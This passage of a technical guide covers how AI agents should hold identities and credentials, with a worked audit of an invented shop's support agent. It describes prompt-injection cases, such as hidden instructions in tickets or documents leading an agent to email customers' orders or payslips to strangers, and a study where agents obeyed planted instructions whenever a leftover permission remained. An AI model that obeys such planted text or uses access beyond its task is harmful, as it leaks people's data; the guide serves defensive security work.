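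The security nonprofit OWASP takes a similar view. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, ranks "Identity and Privilege Abuse" third. The entry covers agents that inherit all of a user's or another agent's access when they need only part of it, and agents that keep credentials from one session and use them in the next. It also covers the *confused deputy*, a program that someone with little access tricks into using its greater access for them. The payroll agent becomes one when it runs on the manager's credentials. OWASP attributes much of the risk to agents that have no distinct identity, and recommends limiting permissions to one task and a short time.

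### Three possible identities

#### The user's identity

The best argument for having an agent use the user's identity is that the company has already decided what each employee may see. If the agent logs in as the junior employee, the payroll system applies his existing limits, and nobody has to design a second set of permissions. This approach also works with services that have no special support for agents.

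But the agent can then do everything the user can do, as Kiro could with its engineer's role. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an October event that he would not want to give an agent his privileges or roles, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

An ordinary OAuth grant is safer than a full login because its scopes limit the agent and the service can usually identify the application. But if one application runs many agents, the service may be unable to identify which one made a request.

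#### The agent's own identity

An agent that works for the whole business has no obvious user whose account it should use. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. It handles every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so he would give it its own account, which can read the queue and change only labels and routing. The agent can work at night, its actions appear under its own name, and an administrator can disable it without locking anybody out.

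This identity suits the payroll agent less well. To answer everyone's questions, the agent would need access to all 400 records, and either the agent or the software around it would have to decide which record each person may see. The agent's account would have the same weakness as the manager's credentials, although it could at least be read-only.

#### A token naming both

A token can also name the user and the agent together. In OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens, the contents of such a token could look like this:

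```
{
  "sub": "junior-employee",
  "act": { "sub": "payroll-agent" },
  "scope": "payslips.read",
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

The `sub` field names the person for whom the agent acts, `act` names the agent, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The service can apply the overlap rule for OAuth grants and also limit the agent to its own permissions. Suppose the payroll agent can read any payslip but can't change them. When the junior employee asks, the agent can read only his payslip, because he can't read anyone else's. When the finance manager asks, it can read all 400 but can't correct them, even though she could.

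Microsoft calls its version the *on-behalf-of* flow. The user signs in to an application, which passes the user's token to the agent's blueprint. The blueprint obtains a second token for the particular agent. Entra checks both and issues a third token for the service the agent needs. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026) adds that users can't approve an agent identity's permissions on a consent screen, so an administrator must approve them in advance through the blueprint.

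When an agent acts for a user, Entra treats the user as the subject of the final token, so an access policy aimed at agent identities does not apply to that token. A company that blocked all agent identities with such a policy might wrongly assume it had stopped every agent. It also needs a policy for the users to stop agents acting for them.

If hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to send a payslip to a stranger, the log will still list both the employee and the agent, although the employee never asked the agent to send it.

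#### Comparing them

| Test | User's login | Agent's own identity | Token naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log names only the user | The log names the agent, but often not who asked | The log can name both |
| Excess access | Everything the user can do | The same access whoever asks | Only what both can do |
| Unattended work | Until the saved login expires | Yes | Only if the user's permission can be renewed |
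| Revocation | May lock the user out too | Disable the agent | Disable the agent, or end one user's permission |

Thakker's rule is to give the agent its own identity for a job that serves the business, and to add the person's identity for a task that serves one person. This is sound advice where services support it. The payroll agent would answer questions about individual pay using a token that names both the employee and the agent. It would run the 3 a.m. report under its own identity, with access to department totals but not individual salaries.

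Many services can't yet accept a token that names both. For those services, a narrow OAuth grant from each user is usually the next best choice, along with the company's own log of the agent's actions.

### Replacing standing credentials

An agent needs a credential whichever identity it uses. Permanent credentials are the easiest to set up, but if one is stolen, the thief can use it for the longest time.

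*Short-lived tokens* reduce that time. If someone steals a one-hour token at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. A short lifetime helps little if the agent also holds the refresh token, which Thakker calls "a long-lived secret by another name".

*Access issued per task* reduces the time when the agent itself can do damage. Microsoft (2026) recommends that an agent normally have a minimal role, receive more access for a particular piece of work and lose it when the work ends. An agent that releases software four times a day, at ten minutes per release, needs permission to change production for 40 minutes, or about 3% of the day. With a permanent credential, it has that permission all day, including while it reads e-mail or bug reports from strangers.

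A person or a program has to approve each increase. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. At the event where Rojas spoke, an adviser to US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a person must always be involved, but Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff for that. A practical compromise is to let software approve routine tasks under fixed rules and ask a person about deletions, payments and new permissions.

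*An intermediary*, often called a proxy or broker, can hold the secret so that the agent never sees it:

1. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a credential.
2. The proxy checks which agent is asking and whether its rules permit the request.
3. It obtains a short-lived credential for the service, or uses a stored key if the service accepts nothing else.
4. It adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer.

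A proxy can also impose limits that a service doesn't offer. For example, a proxy holding PocketOS's token could have forwarded requests about domains and blocked requests to delete a volume, provided the agent could not reach another copy of the token.

Thakker describes several ways proxies fail. If a proxy adds a credential to any request an agent makes, a hijacked agent can misuse the credential without seeing it. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, nobody can tell them apart in the service's logs. And if the secret store runs on the same machine as the agent, the agent may still be able to reach the secret. A proxy therefore needs its own row in the register, listing everything its stored credentials allow.

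### The cost in delays and refusals

Narrow access is less useful if it makes agents slow or stops them from doing legitimate work. Two systems from 2025 give some idea of how large these effects are.

*MiniScope*, by Zhu and colleagues, limits agents that use a person's accounts. It maps a service's permissions to the actions they allow, then selects the smallest set that covers the agent's planned actions. The user approves these permissions through prompts like those on a phone. Because the selection follows fixed rules, instructions in a hostile document can't persuade the system to grant more. In tests with synthetic tasks based on ten popular applications, MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's response time, not counting the time a person needs to answer a prompt.

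*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, presents a stricter system called CaMeL. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every action, so it can refuse to send a file to an address that appeared in a stranger's e-mail. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Wrong refusals don't explain all of that difference, because some tasks failed when the system planned them badly. Still, the results show that stronger protection can make an agent less useful.

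A company can measure wrong refusals in its own work by recording every refusal and asking the agent's owner which ones blocked a legitimate task. Wrong refusals can also weaken security, because people who are tired of them tend to restore the broad credential.

### Whether uptime requires standing access

The usual objection to temporary access is that some agents have to work at any hour. An agent that restarts failed servers, for example, can't wait for an engineer to wake up and log in. This is a real problem in Copilot Studio, where scheduled agents fail once an administrator requires users' credentials.

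Microsoft recommends that an agent keep a permanent identity while its roles and tokens expire, so that it holds no permanent secret or permissions. Cloud platforms already work this way when they supply a service role's temporary credentials to a running program and renew them automatically.

The system that issues the tokens can fail as well, and the agent then stops when its current token expires. Early renewal reduces this risk. An agent that renews its one-hour tokens after 30 minutes has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins, so a shorter outage does not interrupt it. For longer outages, the company can keep an emergency credential that a person has to release and that triggers an alert when used.

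Some access has to be available all the time. An agent that checks servers every minute needs standing permission to read their status, since issuing that permission 1,440 times a day would add little safety. It does not need standing permission to delete the servers. The restart agent could keep its read permission at all times and receive permission to restart one named server when a check fails.

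Microsoft also advises companies to practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials before an emergency. For an agent that must run at all hours, the exercise should include restoring its access, because an administrator who doesn't know how to restore it may hesitate to switch the agent off.

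## One agent audited across development, staging and production

A single agent can inherit every kind of identity described so far. In this invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent that reads tickets, looks up customers' orders and issues refunds of up to $50. The agent records each refund in a staff-only note on the ticket.

### The completed register

The auditor searched for identities starting from both the agent and the services, and found four in each environment. The table omits the fields for storage, expiry and revocation. In the table, "real" means production data.

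| Environment | Identity | Kind | Owner | How the agent reaches it | Can read | Can change | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Developer's cloud account | Personal login | Developer | Saved login on her laptop | Test tickets, test orders, test servers | Test tickets, test orders, test servers | Today |
| Development | Developer's GitHub account | API key (classic token) | Developer | Settings file | Code | Code | Today |
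| Development | Shop's payment account | API key named "test" | Head of payments | `.env` file | Real payments | Real refunds up to $50, real refunds above $50 | Today |
| Development | Developer's e-mail account | Session cookie | Developer | Her browser profile | Her mail | Her mail | Today |
| Staging | `staging-agent` | Service role | Developer | The server supplies it | Test tickets, test orders; real orders through `data-copy` | Test tickets; test orders through `data-copy` | Today |
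| Staging | Shop's test payment account | API key | Head of payments | Environment variable | Test payments | Test refunds | Today |
| Staging | Test help desk's administrator | Session cookie in a file | Developer | Project folder | Test tickets | Test tickets, test users | October |
| Staging | Support mailbox | Delegated permission | Support lead | Mail connector | Support mail | Support mail | June |
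| Production | `support-agent` | Service role | Developer | The server supplies it | Real orders, backups | Backups | Today |
| Production | Agent's help-desk account | Service account | Support lead | Environment variable | Real tickets | Notes on real tickets | Today |
| Production | Shop's payment account | API key | Head of payments | Environment variable | Real payments | Real refunds up to $50, real refunds above $50 | Today |
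| Production | Survey e-mail account | API key | None; its creator left in May | Old settings file | Survey results | Survey mail | March |

Two rows list access left over from experiments. The mailbox permission comes from a trial in which the agent drafted e-mail replies, and the survey key comes from a customer survey.

The payment keys on the laptop and the production server have the same fingerprint. The developer had copied the production key to investigate a failed refund and saved it under the name of the test key it replaced.

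The staging role can assume `data-copy`, a role that reads real orders once a week and writes anonymised copies to the test database. Two other possible chains give the agent no further access in this example. The shop sends login codes to phones, so the agent can't use the developer's mailbox to get into her other accounts, and the shop's GitHub workflows use no secrets.

The $50 limit exists only in the agent's instructions. The payment key permits refunds of any size.

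### Total and excess authority

Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every pair of an operation and a resource that it can bring about, directly or through a credential in its reach. An auditor can count these pairs. Reading test tickets is one power, for example, and changing them is another. The total for an environment is

A = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

where each E is the effective permissions of one reachable identity, including those of any further role it can obtain. The union counts a power once even if several identities permit it. The excess is

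X = A − N

where N is the set of powers the task needs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure excess with the same subtraction. They tested it in a simulator without indirect access, and note that an audit of a live system would have to include such access.

In each environment, the support agent needs to be able to read tickets and orders, write on tickets, and issue refunds of up to $50. In development and staging, it needs this access only for test data.

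In staging, the agent can read test tickets, test orders, real orders, test payments and support mail. It needs the first two, so three are excess. It can change test tickets, test orders, test refunds, test users and support mail, and again three are excess. The same calculation for all three environments gives:

| Environment | Total before (read, change) | Excess before (read, change) | Excess after (read, change) |
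|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 6, 7 | 4, 6 | 1, 0 |
| Staging | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Production | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| All | | 10, 12 | 2, 0 |

The developer had overwritten the test key with the real one, so the agent in development could not reach test refunds, which it needs. This is why development has six excess change powers out of seven. An audit of production alone would have found only 6 of the 22 excess powers. After the clean-up, the agent can still read test payments in two environments, because every key the payment company offers for issuing refunds also allows reading payments.

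Seven of the 22 came from finished work, two from each experiment and three from the refund investigation. Expiry dates would have removed them. The agent never needed the other 15, so the remedy for those is narrower access.

Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of a leftover permission, using a small model, Qwen2 7B, and one simulated mail task. After the agent had sent its approved message, it was given planted text with an instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send remained, and in none of the three where it expired after use. The agent completed its original task in every run, including those where the permission expired. With only one task, the test gives little indication of how often leftover permissions would be misused elsewhere.

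### Permissions that do harm together

Counting powers one by one misses harm that requires two of them. In production, the agent has to read real orders, and the leftover survey key can send e-mail to any address. A stranger could hide instructions in a ticket telling the agent to look up other customers' orders and e-mail them to the stranger's address. This attack would fail if the agent lacked either the survey key or access to the orders.

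*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar pair, a tool that reads a database and one that updates a GitHub project. Each tool passes a security check alone, and the system blocks them only when an agent uses one after the other. An example policy in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) forbids an agent from having both database access and permission to send external e-mail or web requests. An agent that would otherwise receive both loses the outgoing permission. That is also the right choice for the shop, because its agent needs access to the orders but not to e-mail.

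The auditor can look for such combinations by marking each power that brings in text from strangers, exposes private data or sends data out. A mailbox does all three, so the support mailbox was dangerous even without the other staging identities. The check also needs to cover powers the agent no longer holds, because an agent keeps what it has read after its permission to read ends. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues apply the rule to everything the agent has held since its session began.

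Automatic checks for risky combinations of skills produce many false alarms. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 published agent skills and found 651 that passed a check individually. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills for combinations such as reading files and sending data out. After reviewing 200 flagged combinations by hand, the researchers estimated that about 18% of all those flagged are real risks.

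A review should also consider the access the agent can grant to others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data itself but able to approve someone else's access to it.

The cleaned-up production agent still reads strangers' tickets and private orders, and it can issue refunds. The rule that Parkinson and colleagues apply also counts actions that change something outside the agent, such as refunds, so under a strict reading it would forbid this agent. The shop accepts the remaining risk, mainly that a stranger persuades the agent to issue an undeserved $50 refund.

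### Decisions and the order of removal

The auditor ranks the removals using a scale from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to score software that approves or refuses agents' actions. Reversible actions score 1 if they affect only the user's own things and 3 if they affect other people. Irreversible actions score 9 if they affect only the user's own things and 27 if they affect other people or money. Each row below has the score of its worst excess power. When scores are equal, the removals that are easiest to undo come first.

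| Identity | Decision | Reason | Score | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's e-mail session | Remove | The task does not involve her mail | 27 | Run the agent under her user account again |
| Survey key | Remove | The survey has ended | 27 | Reactivate the key |
| Support mailbox permission | Remove | The trial has ended | 27 | The support lead approves it again |
| Payment key on the laptop | Replace with a test key | Development should not move real money | 27 | Issue another key |
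| Payment key in production | Replace with a proxy | The key permits refunds of any size | 27 | Give the agent a new key directly |
| `support-agent` | Narrow to reading orders | The task does not involve backups | 9 | Restore the saved policy |
| Developer's GitHub token | Remove | The task does not involve code | 3 | Run the agent under her user account again |
| Developer's cloud login | Replace with a role for test tickets and orders | The agent needs little of her access | 1 | Run the agent under her user account again |
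| `staging-agent` | Narrow by blocking `data-copy` | Test orders are enough | 1 | Restore the saved policy |
| Saved help-desk session | Remove | The staging role already covers test tickets | 1 | Log in again |
| Test payment key | Keep | Staging needs test refunds | – | – |
| Agent's help-desk account | Keep | It permits only what the task needs | – | – |

The developer still needs her own e-mail, GitHub token and cloud login, so the auditor gives the agent a separate user account on the laptop, one that can't open her files or browser profile. The agent can then no longer use any of her three identities, and she can work as before.

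Disabling the shared payment key straight away would stop real refunds, so the shop first moves the production agent to the proxy, which has a new key. It then disables the old key, which also makes the laptop's copy useless.

The proxy refuses refunds above $50. It also has to limit the total refunded per day and per order. Without the order limit, the agent could return $200 in four refunds of $50. The proxy runs on a separate machine and has its own row in the register.

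The scale underrates the risk to private data. Reading real orders scores 1 because it changes nothing, but nobody can take back leaked data. While the support mailbox was connected, the staging role's access to real orders should have scored 27. Once the mailbox permission is removed, the agent has no obvious way to send the orders out of staging, so narrowing the role is less urgent.

### Retesting from inside each environment

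The auditor repeats the tests using the agent's tools and user account. In development, the auditor plants canaries, which are fake secrets that nothing legitimate would use. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends setting one for each common pattern of secret name and checking that the agent's commands cannot read it. It also warns that some sandboxes restrict the commands an agent starts but not its built-in file-reading tools. So the auditor puts another canary in a file in the developer's home folder and tries to read it with both a command and a built-in tool.

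In staging, the auditor requests the `data-copy` role, tries the mail connector and tries to open the test help desk with the old session file, and all three attempts should fail.

In production, a refund of $50.01 on the shop's own test purchase should fail, and a refund of $50 should succeed. Any further refund on the same order should then fail. Attempts to read a backup or use the old payment or survey key should also fail.

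The agent then handles a set of ordinary tickets in each environment, since a clean-up that blocks normal work will probably not last.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Kind of identity | Who supplied it | Field that would have exposed the problem | Would listing it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | API key | The founder, for another purpose | Can change | No; he thought it covered only domains |
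| GitHub | API key | The user, for the agent | Can read, can change | No; the token also has to be narrower |
| METR | API key | A researcher, for an experiment | Path | Possibly, but the server was open for only several days |
| Amazon | Service role | An engineer, or a set-up tool | Can change | No; people knew the role but misjudged its permissions |
| Atlas and Claude in Chrome | Session cookie | The user, by logging in | Can change, can grant | Often; a user can sign out of a site that the task doesn't need |
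| Salesloft Drift | Delegated permission | The customer's staff | Last use | Only for customers who no longer needed Drift |
| Copilot Studio | Personal login | The agent's maker | Identity | Often; the maker's name shows whose access people are borrowing |

The cases differ most in what people didn't know. METR did not know that the researcher's server was open, and Vercel apparently did not know about its employee's grant to Context AI. A thorough search could have helped both. PocketOS and Amazon knew about the identity but were wrong about its permissions, so somebody needed to check those at the service itself. Many of Drift's customers knew about the connection and wanted it, but the thief took the tokens from the vendor. A better list of identities would not have protected those customers, though narrower access could have limited the damage.

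The evidence also varies in strength. PocketOS, METR, Amazon and Drift's customers suffered actual damage or disruption. The evidence for the GitHub and browser risks comes mainly from attacks that researchers demonstrated, and the payroll agent in Copilot Studio was an invented example. In each of the four real incidents, listing the identity might not have been enough.

### When to audit again

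*A new tool* can bring its own credentials and, like an agent skill, may also be able to use those already on the machine. Surapani and colleagues recommend renewed approval when an agent gains a tool or when a tool's description changes, because either can widen what the agent does without any new code. The auditor should check new tools for harmful combinations with the old ones. For example, giving the shop's agent a tool for e-mailing customers would recreate the danger that the survey key posed.

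*A new model* may use the same permissions differently. Wang and colleagues directly asked agents to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36 of them. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. These models are no longer the newest, but the differences show why a team that changes models should at least repeat its tests. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that the same applies to changes in an agent's instructions, memory or learned skills.

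A departing owner can leave behind working accounts and credentials that nobody watches. *Annual Assessment of the IRS's Information Technology Program for Fiscal Year 2024* reports that 279 of 91,661 users with access to sensitive US tax systems had left but could still use at least one of them. That is only 0.3%, but these were people's accounts, which employers usually track more closely than software accounts. When an owner leaves, the auditor should filter the register by that person's name and reassign or remove each row.

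The end of an experiment is easy to miss because nobody has to announce it. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. A team can set an expiry date when it creates an experiment's credentials, so that they stop working even if nobody notices the experiment has ended.

### How complete inventories are in practice

Surveys suggest that many inventories have gaps, though most of these surveys come from companies that sell products to fix them. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, while 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The title overstates the finding, because a discovered agent is no longer unknown. The survey had 418 responses, and Token Security, which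 sells software for finding agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report*, 82% of 2,001 IT decision-makers were very confident that they could find the software identities with access to production. Only about 30% checked their inventories against actual use in real time, and 90% admitted to some gap. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of agents, 32% kept records that were not real-time, and 8% had none. Most of the rest planned to build one.

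These surveys measure confidence and habits. None compares an inventory with a full count of what exists, because nobody has that count.

An auditor can roughly estimate the total number of rows from the overlap between two searches, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If the first search finds *a* rows, the second finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. At the shop, the search from the agent found 11 of the 12 rows and missed the mailbox permission. The search from the services found nine and missed the payment key's copy on the laptop, the saved session file and the survey key. Eight rows appeared in both, so the estimate is 11 × 9 / 8, or about 12.4.

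This suggests that the auditor missed little, but the method assumes that the two searches are independent. Both searches often miss the same identity, as they might have missed the METR researcher's personal server, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

### Whether the list is out of date once written

Old credentials tend to stay, which weakens the common objection that a register goes out of date with the next new login. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which measures its customers' cloud accounts, reports that among AWS users with an active key, the share with keys over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

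GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes repeated tests of leaked credentials that worked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% a year later, so fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials stopped working that year. A register of credentials like these would still be mostly correct after three months. The results also show that finding a credential does little good unless somebody revokes it.

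An old register's main weakness is therefore that it lacks new identities. The shop can run the same search every night and have a person review only the differences. A fixed script suits this better than an AI agent. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) explains that coding agents with limited time inspect only a part of a large cloud system that they choose themselves. An agent's results might therefore differ from one night to the next only because it looked in different places.

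Shajari proposes a stricter solution in which software recalculates an agent's authority whenever relevant conditions change. Each change raises a version number, and each approval records the version under which it was granted. Suppose a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41, and its limit falls before the order goes out. The system, now at version 42, rejects the order and requires a new approval. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The system also covers only actions that pass through it, so the shop would still need its nightly search to find a key that lets the agent bypass it.
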